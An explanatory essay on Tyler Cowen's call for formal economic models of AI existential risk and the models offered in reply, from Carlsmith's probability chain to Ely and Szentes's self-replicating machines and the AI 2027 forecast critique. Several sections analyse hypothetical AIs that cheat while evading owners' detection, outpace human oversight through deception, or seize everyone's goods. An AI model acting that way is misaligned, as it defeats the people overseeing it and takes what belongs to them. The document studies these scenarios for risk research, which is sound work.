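# Tyler Cowen's challenge to AI-risk forecasters to produce economic models

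## What did Cowen ask AI-risk forecasters for, and was it a fair demand?

Since 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict catastrophe from artificial intelligence to set out their reasoning as formal models, with the assumptions written mathematically so that anyone can derive and check the conclusions. Cowen teaches at George Mason University and, according to a Richmond Fed profile, has run the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok since 2003.

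Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends its control over its future. People who take the risk seriously expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and then systems that surpass people and pursue goals nobody can correct. They developed their case over about twenty years, largely in long essays on LessWrong, a forum for self-described rationalists, and among effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, is the best known of them and among the most pessimistic. Cowen does not dispute that AI matters. In the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, Ryan Bourne named him among the signatories of a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

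### Radical agnosticism

Cowen (2023) first set out his position on 27 March in a blog essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, which The Free Press later reprinted. He begins by saying that in recent decades American dominance abroad has kept Americans fairly safe, and that they have lived without truly radical technological change. He writes that AI is about to end this period of technological stability, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance.

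Nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea of what would follow, and Cowen thinks we are no better at foreseeing the effects of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. In his view, pessimism comes from imagining the future from a blank slate. Destroying is easier than creating, so disaster is easier to describe than a coherent world, and people grow gloomier the longer they try. He considers existential risk a "distant possibility", as he does every other future one might imagine. He still favours research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

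Agnosticism alone doesn't settle whether to proceed, and Cowen raises the objection himself, asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He answers that "ongoing stasis" is not an option. The calm is ending anyway, so the question is whether people gain anything from the disruption. He argues that AI offers cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks, and perhaps a longer period of American leadership. He thinks a pause would let China take the lead and sees no prospect of an international agreement, so he concludes that "we should take the plunge."

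Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with a large rationalist readership, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument but rejected the three he considered. The first is that inventions almost never kill everyone, so the starting estimate should be very low. Alexander objected that the estimate depends on which past cases one counts: about a hundred major inventions with no extinction, or about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. The second is that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 per cent chance. He argued that, by this reasoning, an approaching alien starship would become less dangerous as people thought of more harmless reasons for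 its visit. The third is that an unproved danger counts as zero, which is how, according to Alexander, doctors dismissed human-to-human transmission of the new coronavirus before anyone had studied it. He estimated a 33 per cent chance of human extinction from AI and complained that Cowen gave no number.

The charge is fair when applied to what Cowen wrote about probability. If nobody can foresee the results of AI, nobody can foresee that extinction is a remote prospect either. Any fully specified future is improbable, but loss of human control covers many possible futures. If there are a hundred scenarios, each with a 1 per cent chance, and humans lose control in forty of them, the risk of losing control is 40 per cent. But Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He holds that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 per cent, yet someone equally ignorant about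 extinction, prosperity and something in between would give each a third.

The charge that Cowen infers safety from ignorance does not fit his reason for going ahead. In a passage on stasis that Alexander's long quotation leaves out, Cowen compares two uncertain paths and picks the one that at least brings benefits. However, that comparison works only if the dangers on the two paths are roughly similar in size, and Cowen gives no reason to think they are. A weaker United States and a more violent century would be grave losses, but unlike extinction, they are losses that countries can recover from. Cowen also treats the end of the technological calm as settled. Since AI is the main thing ending it, he is assuming that nobody can slow AI down, and his only support for this is the poor record of bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

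Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the essay almost line by line. Cowen wrote that everyone must eventually board some plane, and Mowshowitz replied that he would get to work on aircraft safety. He shares Cowen's attitude to nearly every other technology, and even to GPT-4, the leading model at the time, but disagrees about what counts as a specific scenario. In the scenario he offers, people build something more intelligent and faster than themselves that can copy itself, and somebody gives it an open-ended goal. Gaining control of the future would serve almost any such goal, so Mowshowitz expects that people would lose control in one way or another, and that most of what followed would be worthless by human standards.

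Mowshowitz's answer is the right kind to give an agnostic, because we can justify a claim about a broad class of outcomes without knowing the details. But each step holds "by default", and he does not say how strong the default is or what would overturn it. Cowen then asked for that sort of detail.

### "Model this!"

In April 2023 Cowen discussed a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Hendrycks argues that natural selection works on any population whose members vary and compete, whether or not they are alive. He expects companies and armies under pressure from rivals to adopt the most effective AIs and hand them more and more decisions. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so over time the less scrupulous AI wins more business and its makers produce more copies of it. Hendrycks calls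 the resulting traits selfish, meaning that they spread an AI's information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. Careful developers do not solve the problem if careless ones can outcompete them.

Cowen replied in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, whose title also includes the words "Model this!" He attributes to Hendrycks a probability of doom above 80 per cent and asks how secure a model should be before a well-known figure announces such a number. He points out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models of competition, and asks why not use them. In particular, he wants a model to reflect that people will keep and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, and that people can write principal-agent contracts with AIs.

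Hendrycks's own materials make the point about pleasing AIs easy to state. He cites the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits evolve. Leaving aside changes between parent and copy, it gives the change in a trait's average as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves and w̄ is the average of w. If z is selfishness, Hendrycks expects the covariance to be positive. Cowen suspects that it is negative for as long as people do the choosing, since few employers look for ruthless staff.

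Which of them is right depends on whether buyers can tell a helpful AI from one that only looks helpful. Suppose that makers copy AIs in proportion to their earnings, that cheating raises an AI's earnings by a tenth, and that owners catch and scrap a share q of the cheating AIs in each round. Cheating then spreads if 1.1 × (1 − q) is greater than 1, or when owners catch less than about 9 per cent of the cheating AIs. This toy model proves nothing about real AI, but it turns the disagreement into something people can investigate, namely whether detection keeps pace as AIs get better at hiding what they do. Cowen's request was reasonable for an argument that takes its mechanism from biology.

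Cowen's point concerns principal-agent contracts, in which one party, the principal, sets terms of reward to get another, the agent, to act in its interest when it cannot fully observe the agent's effort. Suppose an agent who makes effort e produces output worth e on average, plus or minus luck, at a personal cost of e²/2. Output minus cost is greatest at e = 1, where the joint gain is 1/2. If the principal pays the agent half the output, the agent maximizes e/2 − e²/2 by choosing e = 1/2, and the joint gain falls to 3/8. If the agent instead pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps all the output, the agent maximizes e − e²/2 by choosing e = 1, and a fee just under 1/2 gives the principal nearly all of the gain. Economists call this a first-best result because the principal does as well as if it could observe and direct the agent's effort.

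The arrangement suits a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average gain, because the agent now bears all the risk. A risk-averse agent wants compensation for bearing it. In the standard textbook case, the principal's best choice is to leave such an agent a share of 1/(1 + rσ²), where r measures the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of output. At rσ² = 1, the agent keeps half and makes half the effort a risk-neutral agent would. This is the shirking Cowen expects from risk-averse AIs, and he adds that people might stop investing in AIs that shirk.

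All of this assumes that someone can enforce the contract. The agent pays the fee only because a court or the principal can force it to, and an AI strong enough to keep both the output and the fee is better off keeping them, whatever its level of effort. The output must also include everything the principal cares about, because an agent that keeps the profit and isn't charged for damage has no reason to avoid causing it. With human workers, employers handle these problems through courts, police and dismissal. Existential risk concerns AI that can defeat such institutions, so the contract result applies only until AI gains that power. Cowen partly concedes this when he limits his two features to an early period. Those features could still matter a great deal, because in that period people decide which AIs to build and how much to entrust to them.

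Richard Ngo, then on the governance team at OpenAI, replied to Cowen in a comment that Cowen republished in *From the comments, on AI safety* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Ngo agreed that alignment researchers had done too little to put their arguments into formal papers, but doubted that a formal model would "shed much light here". He wanted to establish power-seeking AGI as a credible scientific hypothesis, which he thought would be enough to make further study a priority. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it does not support a probability above 80 per cent, since a hypothesis can be credible at a much lower probability. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen treated the scarcity of refereed, model-based papers as a warning sign, but granted that it did not make the claims wrong.

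### Tested against data

Cowen widened the demand in an EconTalk interview with the economist Russ Roberts, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 15 May 2023. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces two excerpts. Cowen recalls asking well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. He says that for COVID and climate change, people can look at many models, decide whether they like them, and see them "tested against data". For AGI, he says, after some twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." Readers immediately disputed this by naming existing work.

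In April Cowen had asked Hendrycks for explicit assumptions. Now he was also asking for a test against data, which is much harder to supply. COVID is a convenient comparison because forecasts of its spread can be checked quickly. In the simplest epidemic model, infections change at the rate βSI − γI, where S is the share of people who can still catch the disease, I is the share who have it, β measures how easily it spreads, and γ measures how fast people recover. Early case counts give rough values for β and γ, which are enough to forecast the next month's infections, and a month later anyone can check the forecast. Climate scientists can run their models over the past century and compare the results with the thermometer record. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have no case counts to work from, and if it happened, nobody would be left to check their forecasts.

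A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* objected with an example about animals. Suppose someone ten million years ago had been asked for a data-tested model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth would have won a fight, and there was no trend of sloth deaths to extrapolate. Anyone who wanted to warn of the danger would have had to tell speculative stories about chimpanzee descendants inventing weapons. The example is a good argument against ignoring every danger that lacks data. It is weaker support for believing speculative stories, because the commenter picked, in hindsight, the one lineage that did take over. Someone who had worried on similar grounds about every clever animal of the time would have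 raised many false alarms.

Another commenter in the same thread, who offered $300 for an explicit model, showed that parts of the argument for AI risk can be tested. Many of the frightening scenarios rely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that produces its own abilities. The commenter compared two examples of such a process. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover the available ore. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, can also repeatedly recompile itself with better settings, using each version to help produce the next, but nobody expects runaway improvement. The two examples differ in how capability grows as resources are added.

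The commenter wanted to know which curves produce a jump of several orders of magnitude on fixed hardware, then with more hardware to rent or buy, and then with investment in chip factories. The commenter also wanted those curves compared with measured trends in deep learning, and said that a model needs more work if it implies that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982. A model of the kind requested would not yield a probability of extinction, but it could show that one step in the argument is weak or strong, and people could check that step before any catastrophe.

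A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made the opposite complaint, that a mathematical model would be no help at all. The commenter argued that nobody knows which technical paths are open, whether they lead to AGI, or what an AGI would want at first or later on. Modelling despite that ignorance would be "pretense of knowledge", and even less productive than arguing over whether the chance of doom is 1, 10 or 99 per cent. The phrase comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it in his 1974 Nobel lecture to warn his profession against false precision about systems too complex to measure. The objection has some force against Cowen's demand, since he had told his readers in March to let their "inner Hayekian" pull them away from worries about AI. It is sound against a model that produces a single figure for doom. But a model can also show which unknown the answer depends on without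 pretending to know its value. In the toy case, that unknown is the share of cheats that owners catch.

### Can an agnostic ask for models?

Cowen can consistently believe that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and still ask those who claim to foresee them to show their working. But it is unclear what could satisfy him. If radical technologies are as unpredictable as Cowen claims in the March essay, any model of AI catastrophe will fail however well it is built, and forecasters who accept his invitation to "join the discourse of science" cannot persuade him. In the interview, he talked as though a good model might persuade him, but for that to be possible he would have to give up the flat claim that "no one can foresee those futures".

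Mowshowitz accepted much of the agnostic's point. In *AI #12*, a May 2023 issue of his newsletter, he discussed Ngo's advice on Knightian uncertainty, the gaps in one's picture of the world that one cannot account for directly. He agreed that forecasters should allow for it and, better still, report their estimates with and without that allowance. His own estimate of the chance of doom was substantially lower with the allowance, though still very high. He also warned that appeals to Knightian uncertainty can hide "isolated demands for rigor", standards of proof that people apply to only one side of a dispute.

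Cowen is open to that charge. In the March essay, he predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and says it may prolong American dominance. He supports these forecasts about a radical technology with historical analogy and no model. Mowshowitz later suggested a motive in *The Dial of Progress* (June 2023). He wrote that Cowen may believe public debate has a single dial, for more progress or less, and that any talk of extinction turns it down in every area, from housing to energy. Mowshowitz admits this is a guess, and even if it is true, it doesn't affect the merit of Cowen's arguments.

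The episode description that Cowen shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* gives a more direct defence of the uneven standard: the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. On this view, whoever wants to restrict other people must make the case first. Many people accept that presumption for ordinary technologies, where society can correct a mistake afterwards. The presumption is harder to defend when nobody could correct the mistake, and it gives no grounds for calling the risk distant.

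## Which models were offered in answer, and what do they show?

### Chains of judged probabilities

One work that readers cited against Cowen's claim was Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith splits the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

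| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
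| Some deployed AI seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He asks readers not to put much confidence in any of these numbers. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, so they may treat the premises as more independent than they are. They also hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so a longer list tends to give a lower result. And catastrophe could happen in a way the list leaves out. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Small changes compound, so adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises would raise the result from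 5 per cent to 12.

Cowen had asked for a model of how the world is supposed to end. Carlsmith explains how, but in prose. For the fourth premise, he weighs the pressure on careless developers to deploy early against the warning that smaller accidents would give, but none of that reasoning enters the arithmetic. If a government made developers pay for the damage their systems cause, an economist with a model of developers' profits could work out how many would delay a release. Anyone using the six premises would have to guess a new probability.

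*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of the chain, built by a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk. The user sets a probability for each premise with a slider, sees the product and compares it with other researchers' estimates. Open Philanthropy had asked those researchers to review the original report, and the median of their answers implies a risk of 9.15 per cent. The modellers also fitted a curve to the spread of opinion. On that curve, about a tenth of experts put the risk above 17 per cent and a twentieth put it above 27 per cent. The modellers admit that it would be hard to defend a decision based on an average of such scattered views.

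They hope a shared model will help opponents find the assumption they disagree about. They cite a long dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan once they had a model to argue over. Unlike the parties to that dispute, who could study real platforms, people who disagree about the sliders have only each other's judgement to go on.

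A defender of the project argued online that COVID models, Cowen's favourite comparison, also rely only partly on equations. The equations cover infection, but forecasting how the public will behave takes other methods, and nobody has an equation for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a nuclear weapon. Another reader replied that Cowen wanted a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and the AIs themselves, and that he would want it to cover the very step the defender took as given, "misaligned AI can cause catastrophes". The defender has a fair point about how much mathematics anyone can demand, but the other reader better understood what Cowen was asking for.

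The reader who posted the EconTalk excerpts in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* also linked to a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. The question was whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge such a model by 15 October 2023. A commenter there had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then falls rapidly once the AIs' skill at deception overtakes human oversight. The commenter sent it to Cowen, and they agreed that it was "cool, but not actual evidence". Later that October, after the market's deadline, Cowen announced on Marginal Revolution that "we finally have a model of some of these claims", referring to a paper by two economists.

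### Machines that make machines

Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, share Hendrycks's premise that whatever copies itself fastest comes to dominate. But in their model, firms buy machines in ordinary competitive markets and use them to produce things for people, and machines and people do not compete directly.

Production needs hardware and electricity, and the supply of electricity is fixed. Firms can turn output into consumer goods or new hardware, but each round of production uses up the old hardware, so some output must replace it. For example, suppose output is 4HE/(H + E), where H is hardware and E is electricity, fixed at 1. With one unit of hardware, output is 2. One unit of output replaces the hardware and people consume the other, which is the most they can have. With two units of hardware, consumption falls to 2/3. With three,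 output is 3, and all of it is needed to replace the hardware.

Software on each machine determines how it splits its output between copies of itself and consumer goods. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and uses what is left to make consumer goods. People cannot rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine receives. In the efficient economy, every machine is of type 1 and replaces itself exactly. If a copying error produces a machine of type 1.1 and firms treat it like any other, it has 1.1 descendants after one round, 1.21 after two, and nearly 14,000 after a hundred. Each of them makes fewer consumer goods than a type 1 machine.

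Whether this happens depends on how much buyers can see of a machine's software. If they can read it perfectly, the market can put a price of zero on types above 1. Firms then have no reason to spend electricity on making those types, and they die out. If buyers can see none of it, every machine sells at the same price and receives the same amount of electricity. The efficient economy then collapses after even the smallest copying error, and the only stable outcome is for machines to make nothing but more machines.

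The main result concerns the case in between, where buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine made. Let a be the largest possible error in the reading and G the cumulative distribution of errors. A normal machine never gives a reading above 1 + a, so a machine of type h passes as normal with probability G(1 + a − h). Even if owners scrap every copy made by a machine that fails, its type spreads when

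h × G(1 + a − h) > 1.

This is the condition from the toy model of cheating AIs in the previous section, except that the chance of detection now depends on how much the machine cheats. Ely and Szentes prove that some type just above 1 satisfies it, however small a is. Halving the cheating halves the machine's gain but cuts its chance of being caught by far more than half. If errors never exceed 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit, owners catch a machine with 1 per cent extra copies only 0.5 per cent of the time, and the number of machines of its type grows by about 0.5 per cent a round. Human consumption eventually falls to zero.

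That proof needs the largest errors to be vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, owners would catch the same machine 5 per cent of the time, and its type would shrink by about 4 per cent a round. Whether imperfect transparency dooms the economy therefore depends on how quickly the chance of detection falls as the cheating gets smaller. Buyers in the model also take any reading that a normal machine could give as proof that the machine is normal. Real buyers who knew about copying errors would become suspicious of a line of machines whose readings were repeatedly slightly high.

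The least realistic assumption for today's AI is that nobody can install better software. Developers now choose which systems to copy, and if consumption began to fall, they could go back to an older version. The assumption becomes more plausible as AI takes over training its successors, and the two economists suggest reading the model that way. They don't say how long the decline would take, so it is unclear whether people would have time to react.

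Cowen proposed three changes in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. The first was to drop constant returns to scale (the assumption that doubling every input doubles output), because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This would limit the stock of machines, but the fixed supply of electricity already does that, and a rare type can still displace the normal one if rising costs affect both equally.

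Cowen's second suggestion was a richer set of contracts because, as he read the draft, people's only response to detecting a mutant machine was to destroy it. He asked whether the machines are risk-neutral, in which case a contract should be able to align them. The machines in this model have no attitude to risk, because each follows a fixed rule and does not respond to rewards. Studying contracts would require a different model, in which AIs change their behaviour when the terms change and, for the reasons given earlier, someone is able to enforce those terms. Finally, Cowen suggested mutants that reproduce at the expense of other machines rather than people. This could change the result, because people in this model lose only the consumer goods that mutants fail to make, and they might keep those goods if the mutants fed on each other.

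These are specific proposals that someone could work through, which is what Cowen wanted from a model. He was also content to discuss the paper as a draft.

### Trade or seizure

Ely and Szentes leave out what most people mean by an AI takeover, in which a powerful system takes what it wants. In 2024 a blogger on LessWrong who works on AI safety modeled this kind of takeover, starting from the exchange economy in graduate textbooks. Several traders each begin with some goods, always prefer more to less and trade at market prices. One of them is a superintelligent AI, which may kill everyone else and take their goods before trading starts. The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which it does so, and that no other equilibrium is better for it. The proof is short because the AI can't do better than owning all the goods.

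An example with one AI and one human shows where the conclusion comes from. Suppose there are two goods, and each party's utility is the square root of the product of the amounts it holds. The AI starts with 1 unit of the first good and 3 of the second, and the human has 3 and 1. Without trade, each has a utility of √3, or about 1.73. With trade, each ends up with 2 of both goods and a utility of 2. If the AI seizes everything, it has 4 of both and a utility of 4. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, an attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected utility of 4p, so seizure is better than trade only when p is greater than one half. If the fighting destroys a quarter of the goods, p must be greater than two thirds.

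The blogger says that the theorem sets p at 1, and presents the model as a way to make sceptics state where they disagree. Many sceptics would reply that no AI will be able to defeat everyone else, and the model provides no evidence for or against that claim.

The model also leaves out production, and one reader suggested adding the goods people could keep making for the AI. Suppose both sides receive the same goods again every year, but the human's share stops if the human dies. A successful seizure then raises the AI's utility by 2 units in the year it happens and lowers it by about 0.27 units in every later year. An AI that values next year's utility at more than about 88 per cent of this year's would rather trade, even if it were certain to win. But if the human's share comes from land or factories the AI can run alone, the AI loses nothing in later years by killing the human. So the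 danger depends on whether people still contribute something an AI cannot replace, a question economists know how to study.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked instead how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that running AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, that each year of it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that society can stop at any time and keep its gains. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10 per cent growth then only just makes up for a 1 per cent risk. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run AI for 40 years and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption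 fades faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), it should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 per cent. The model is informative about policy, but it takes the risk of extinction as an input, so it gives someone who doubts the 1 per cent figure no reason to accept it.

### AI 2027 and peer review

The best-known attempt to put numbers on AI takeoff was AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It centres on a story, written by Scott Alexander, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then either kills everyone or does not, depending on what governments do. Appendices and computer code support the dates. In June, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, examined the part that forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times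 as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The dispute was about when powerful AI will arrive, not about the mechanism of catastrophe that Cowen had asked to see in 2023.

The simpler of the group's two methods uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a given success rate. The forecasters started from 15 minutes at 80 per cent success. In the version to which they gave about 40 per cent of their probability, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to

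4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite within four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a start of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

The shape of the curve also makes large disagreements look small. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while another thought a month and a half would be enough. Before the model's other adjustments, the curve reaches those two thresholds about eight months apart, compared with more than two years if the doubling time were constant.

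titotal found other faults as well. The forecasters assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, but running their formula backwards implies that progress was 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of them had put the gain at 3 to 30 per cent. Their preferred second method begins with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the code never uses the fit. The forecasters had typed in their own dates instead. A graph that they shared widely described each doubling as 15 per cent easier, where the model used 10, and Lifland confirmed that it did not come from the model. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

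Cowen called the critique excellent in his Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*. He wrote that he had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and he saw the episode as vindication. It vindicates him only in part, because AI 2027 already had a formal model, and the equations and simulations seem to have made readers trust it more than they should have. The critic, titotal, did not ask for a better model, declined to offer an alternative forecast, and advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. That position is closer to Cowen's agnosticism of March 2023 than to his call for models.

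Cowen has a stronger case on peer review. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, took him to mean that the group should have submitted its work to a journal, and called the idea absurd. The group had published its work, a capable critic called titotal had found mistakes, and the group was fixing them. "This is the peer! This is the review!" Mowshowitz wrote. He accepted several of titotal's criticisms, including the one about the speed-up and the one that the forecasters had allowed for too little uncertainty. But he thought titotal was holding a forecast of human affairs to the standards of physics. People have to make decisions about AI anyway, and he thought that without a rough model they would usually rely on a made-up number.

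A commenter under Mowshowitz's post objected that peer review should come before publication, because most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it unreviewed. Another reader added that an independent editor can insist on corrections, while authors answering a blog post can choose which points to address. They have a point, since almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and titotal looked into the model only because it kept spreading. A review that starts that late reaches few of the early readers.

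It is less certain that journal referees would have caught the errors. The group reported that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before it came out, yet the errors remained. A referee would surely have asked for the equation of the main curve, which the write-up described only in words, and the 45-month limit follows from that equation in a line of algebra. But someone had to read the code to discover that the RE-Bench fit played no part in the results, and many referees don't read code. Review can also take a year or more, which is a long time for a forecast about 2027. Economists deal with this delay by circulating drafts during review, as Ely and Szentes did.

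Lifland saw the critique in draft and had revised his model by the time it appeared. The new version treated the 10 per cent figure as uncertain and put the arrival of a superhuman coder about two years later, with a median of 2030 under his preferred method. He also agreed to drop one argument that pointed the wrong way, promised to correct the website and offered titotal a $500 bounty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, had meanwhile moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. Lifland kept the accelerating curve, and his new model gave about a 90 per cent probability that growth would eventually follow it, though often only at very long horizons. He reasoned that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland agreed more checking against data would be good,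 but said it wasn't yet feasible for a model that included everything relevant.

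## Why does Cowen expect AI to change the economy slowly?

Cowen doubts that AI takeoff, the period in which AI becomes far more capable and transforms the economy, will be fast. Even if the AI 2027 forecasters had the right date for a superhuman coder, he would expect most of the economy to take decades to catch up. In an interview recorded at the Progress Conference in 2024 and published on 9 January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would not bring growth of 20 per cent a year or more. Cowen expected AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth, and on 3 February he set out his reasons in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025).

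None of those reasons depends on doubting the technology. Cowen trusts AI researchers on what AI will be able to do, but he thinks they are "basically totally wrong" about diffusion, the spread of a new technology through firms, households and governments. He sides instead with the economists and historians who study diffusion.

### Cost disease and bottlenecks

Sectors where output per worker grows slowly become more expensive and take up a growing share of spending, which economists call cost disease. A string quartet, for example, needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but the players earn far more, because otherwise they would take jobs in industries where output per worker has grown. Cowen estimates that government, health care, education and non-profits make up roughly half of the American economy, and guesses that they will take about 30 years to adopt AI or be replaced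 by something else.

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. A barber's pay rises because he could work elsewhere, but AI could give every barbershop a thousand times the staff. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general problem. When one input becomes plentiful, output depends on the inputs that are still scarce, which economists call bottlenecks.

As an illustration, suppose that half of the work on every product falls to AI and half to people, and that neither can replace the other. Output is then

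1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H),

where A is the speed of the AI's half and H the speed of the human half. With H fixed at 1, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts output from 1 to 1.82, and raising it to 100 lifts output to 1.98. Output never reaches 2, because a job that takes one day of AI work and one day of human work still takes a day when the AI's part is instant. The formula also describes cost disease, if A and H stand for productivity in a fast and a slow sector and consumers want the two products in fixed proportions. By the time A reaches 10, about 91 per cent of workers have moved to the slow sector.

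Cowen gives medicine as an example. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how many the Food and Drug Administration can approve. Other bottlenecks he names are energy, employees who hate AI, and voters who don't want their world to change. He also points out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

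### The weakest participant

Cowen takes a more extreme version of the argument from the O-ring model, in which, as he describes it, the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole group. In basketball, for example, opponents can keep passing to whichever player the worst defender is guarding. Cowen expects people to be the worst performers in many teams that include AI, so much of the AI's extra ability will be wasted.

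The economist Michael Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and his version implies larger gains from AI. In it, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others. If a team does ten tasks, each at 90 per cent quality, the result is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent of a perfect one. If AI then does nine of them perfectly, the result is worth 90 per cent, more than two and a half times as much. After that, the result can improve only if the person does the tenth task better. The model supports Cowen's view that the gains run out, but they may be large before they do.

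Cowen also infers from wages that adding intelligence to the economy would not raise productivity dramatically, since people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. He told Patel that very successful people combine eight or nine strengths, and that such combinations are scarce. Patel replied that AIs would be conscientious as well as clever and would work around the clock. Cowen agreed but did not change his forecast.

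Cowen's argument from wages is his weakest. Wages reflect what employers pay for somewhat brighter people within the human range. They leave out most of what an inventor's work is worth to everyone else, and they can't reflect the value of a million copies of a company's best engineer, because no employer has ever been able to make them.

The history of how earlier technologies spread is better evidence for slow change. Electricity took up to forty years to have its full effect, partly because factories gained little from swapping a steam engine for one large electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, but he notes that new technologies have usually taken longer than even sophisticated observers expected.

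He also points out that North American growth has usually stayed close to 2 per cent a year, though he admits he can't satisfactorily explain why. A chart in Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares American income per person since 1870 with a line rising at 2 per cent a year. That period includes the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. But a steady rate can change. Patel gave the example of a farmer in 2000 BC, who would have been wrong to expect a much longer record of almost no growth to continue forever. Cowen answered that the farmer would still have waited a long time for growth to speed up.

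### How much is half a point?

Cowen calls his figure "very much a guess", but he told Patel that over 30 or 40 years it would make "an enormous difference" and transform the world. Growth of 2.5 per cent rather than 2 makes an economy about 16 per cent larger after 30 years and 22 per cent larger after 40. An economy growing at 2 per cent would take about seven more years to reach the first size and ten more to reach the second. That gain is valuable but would hardly transform the world. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports Cowen's view that it would be enough to keep the American national debt manageable.

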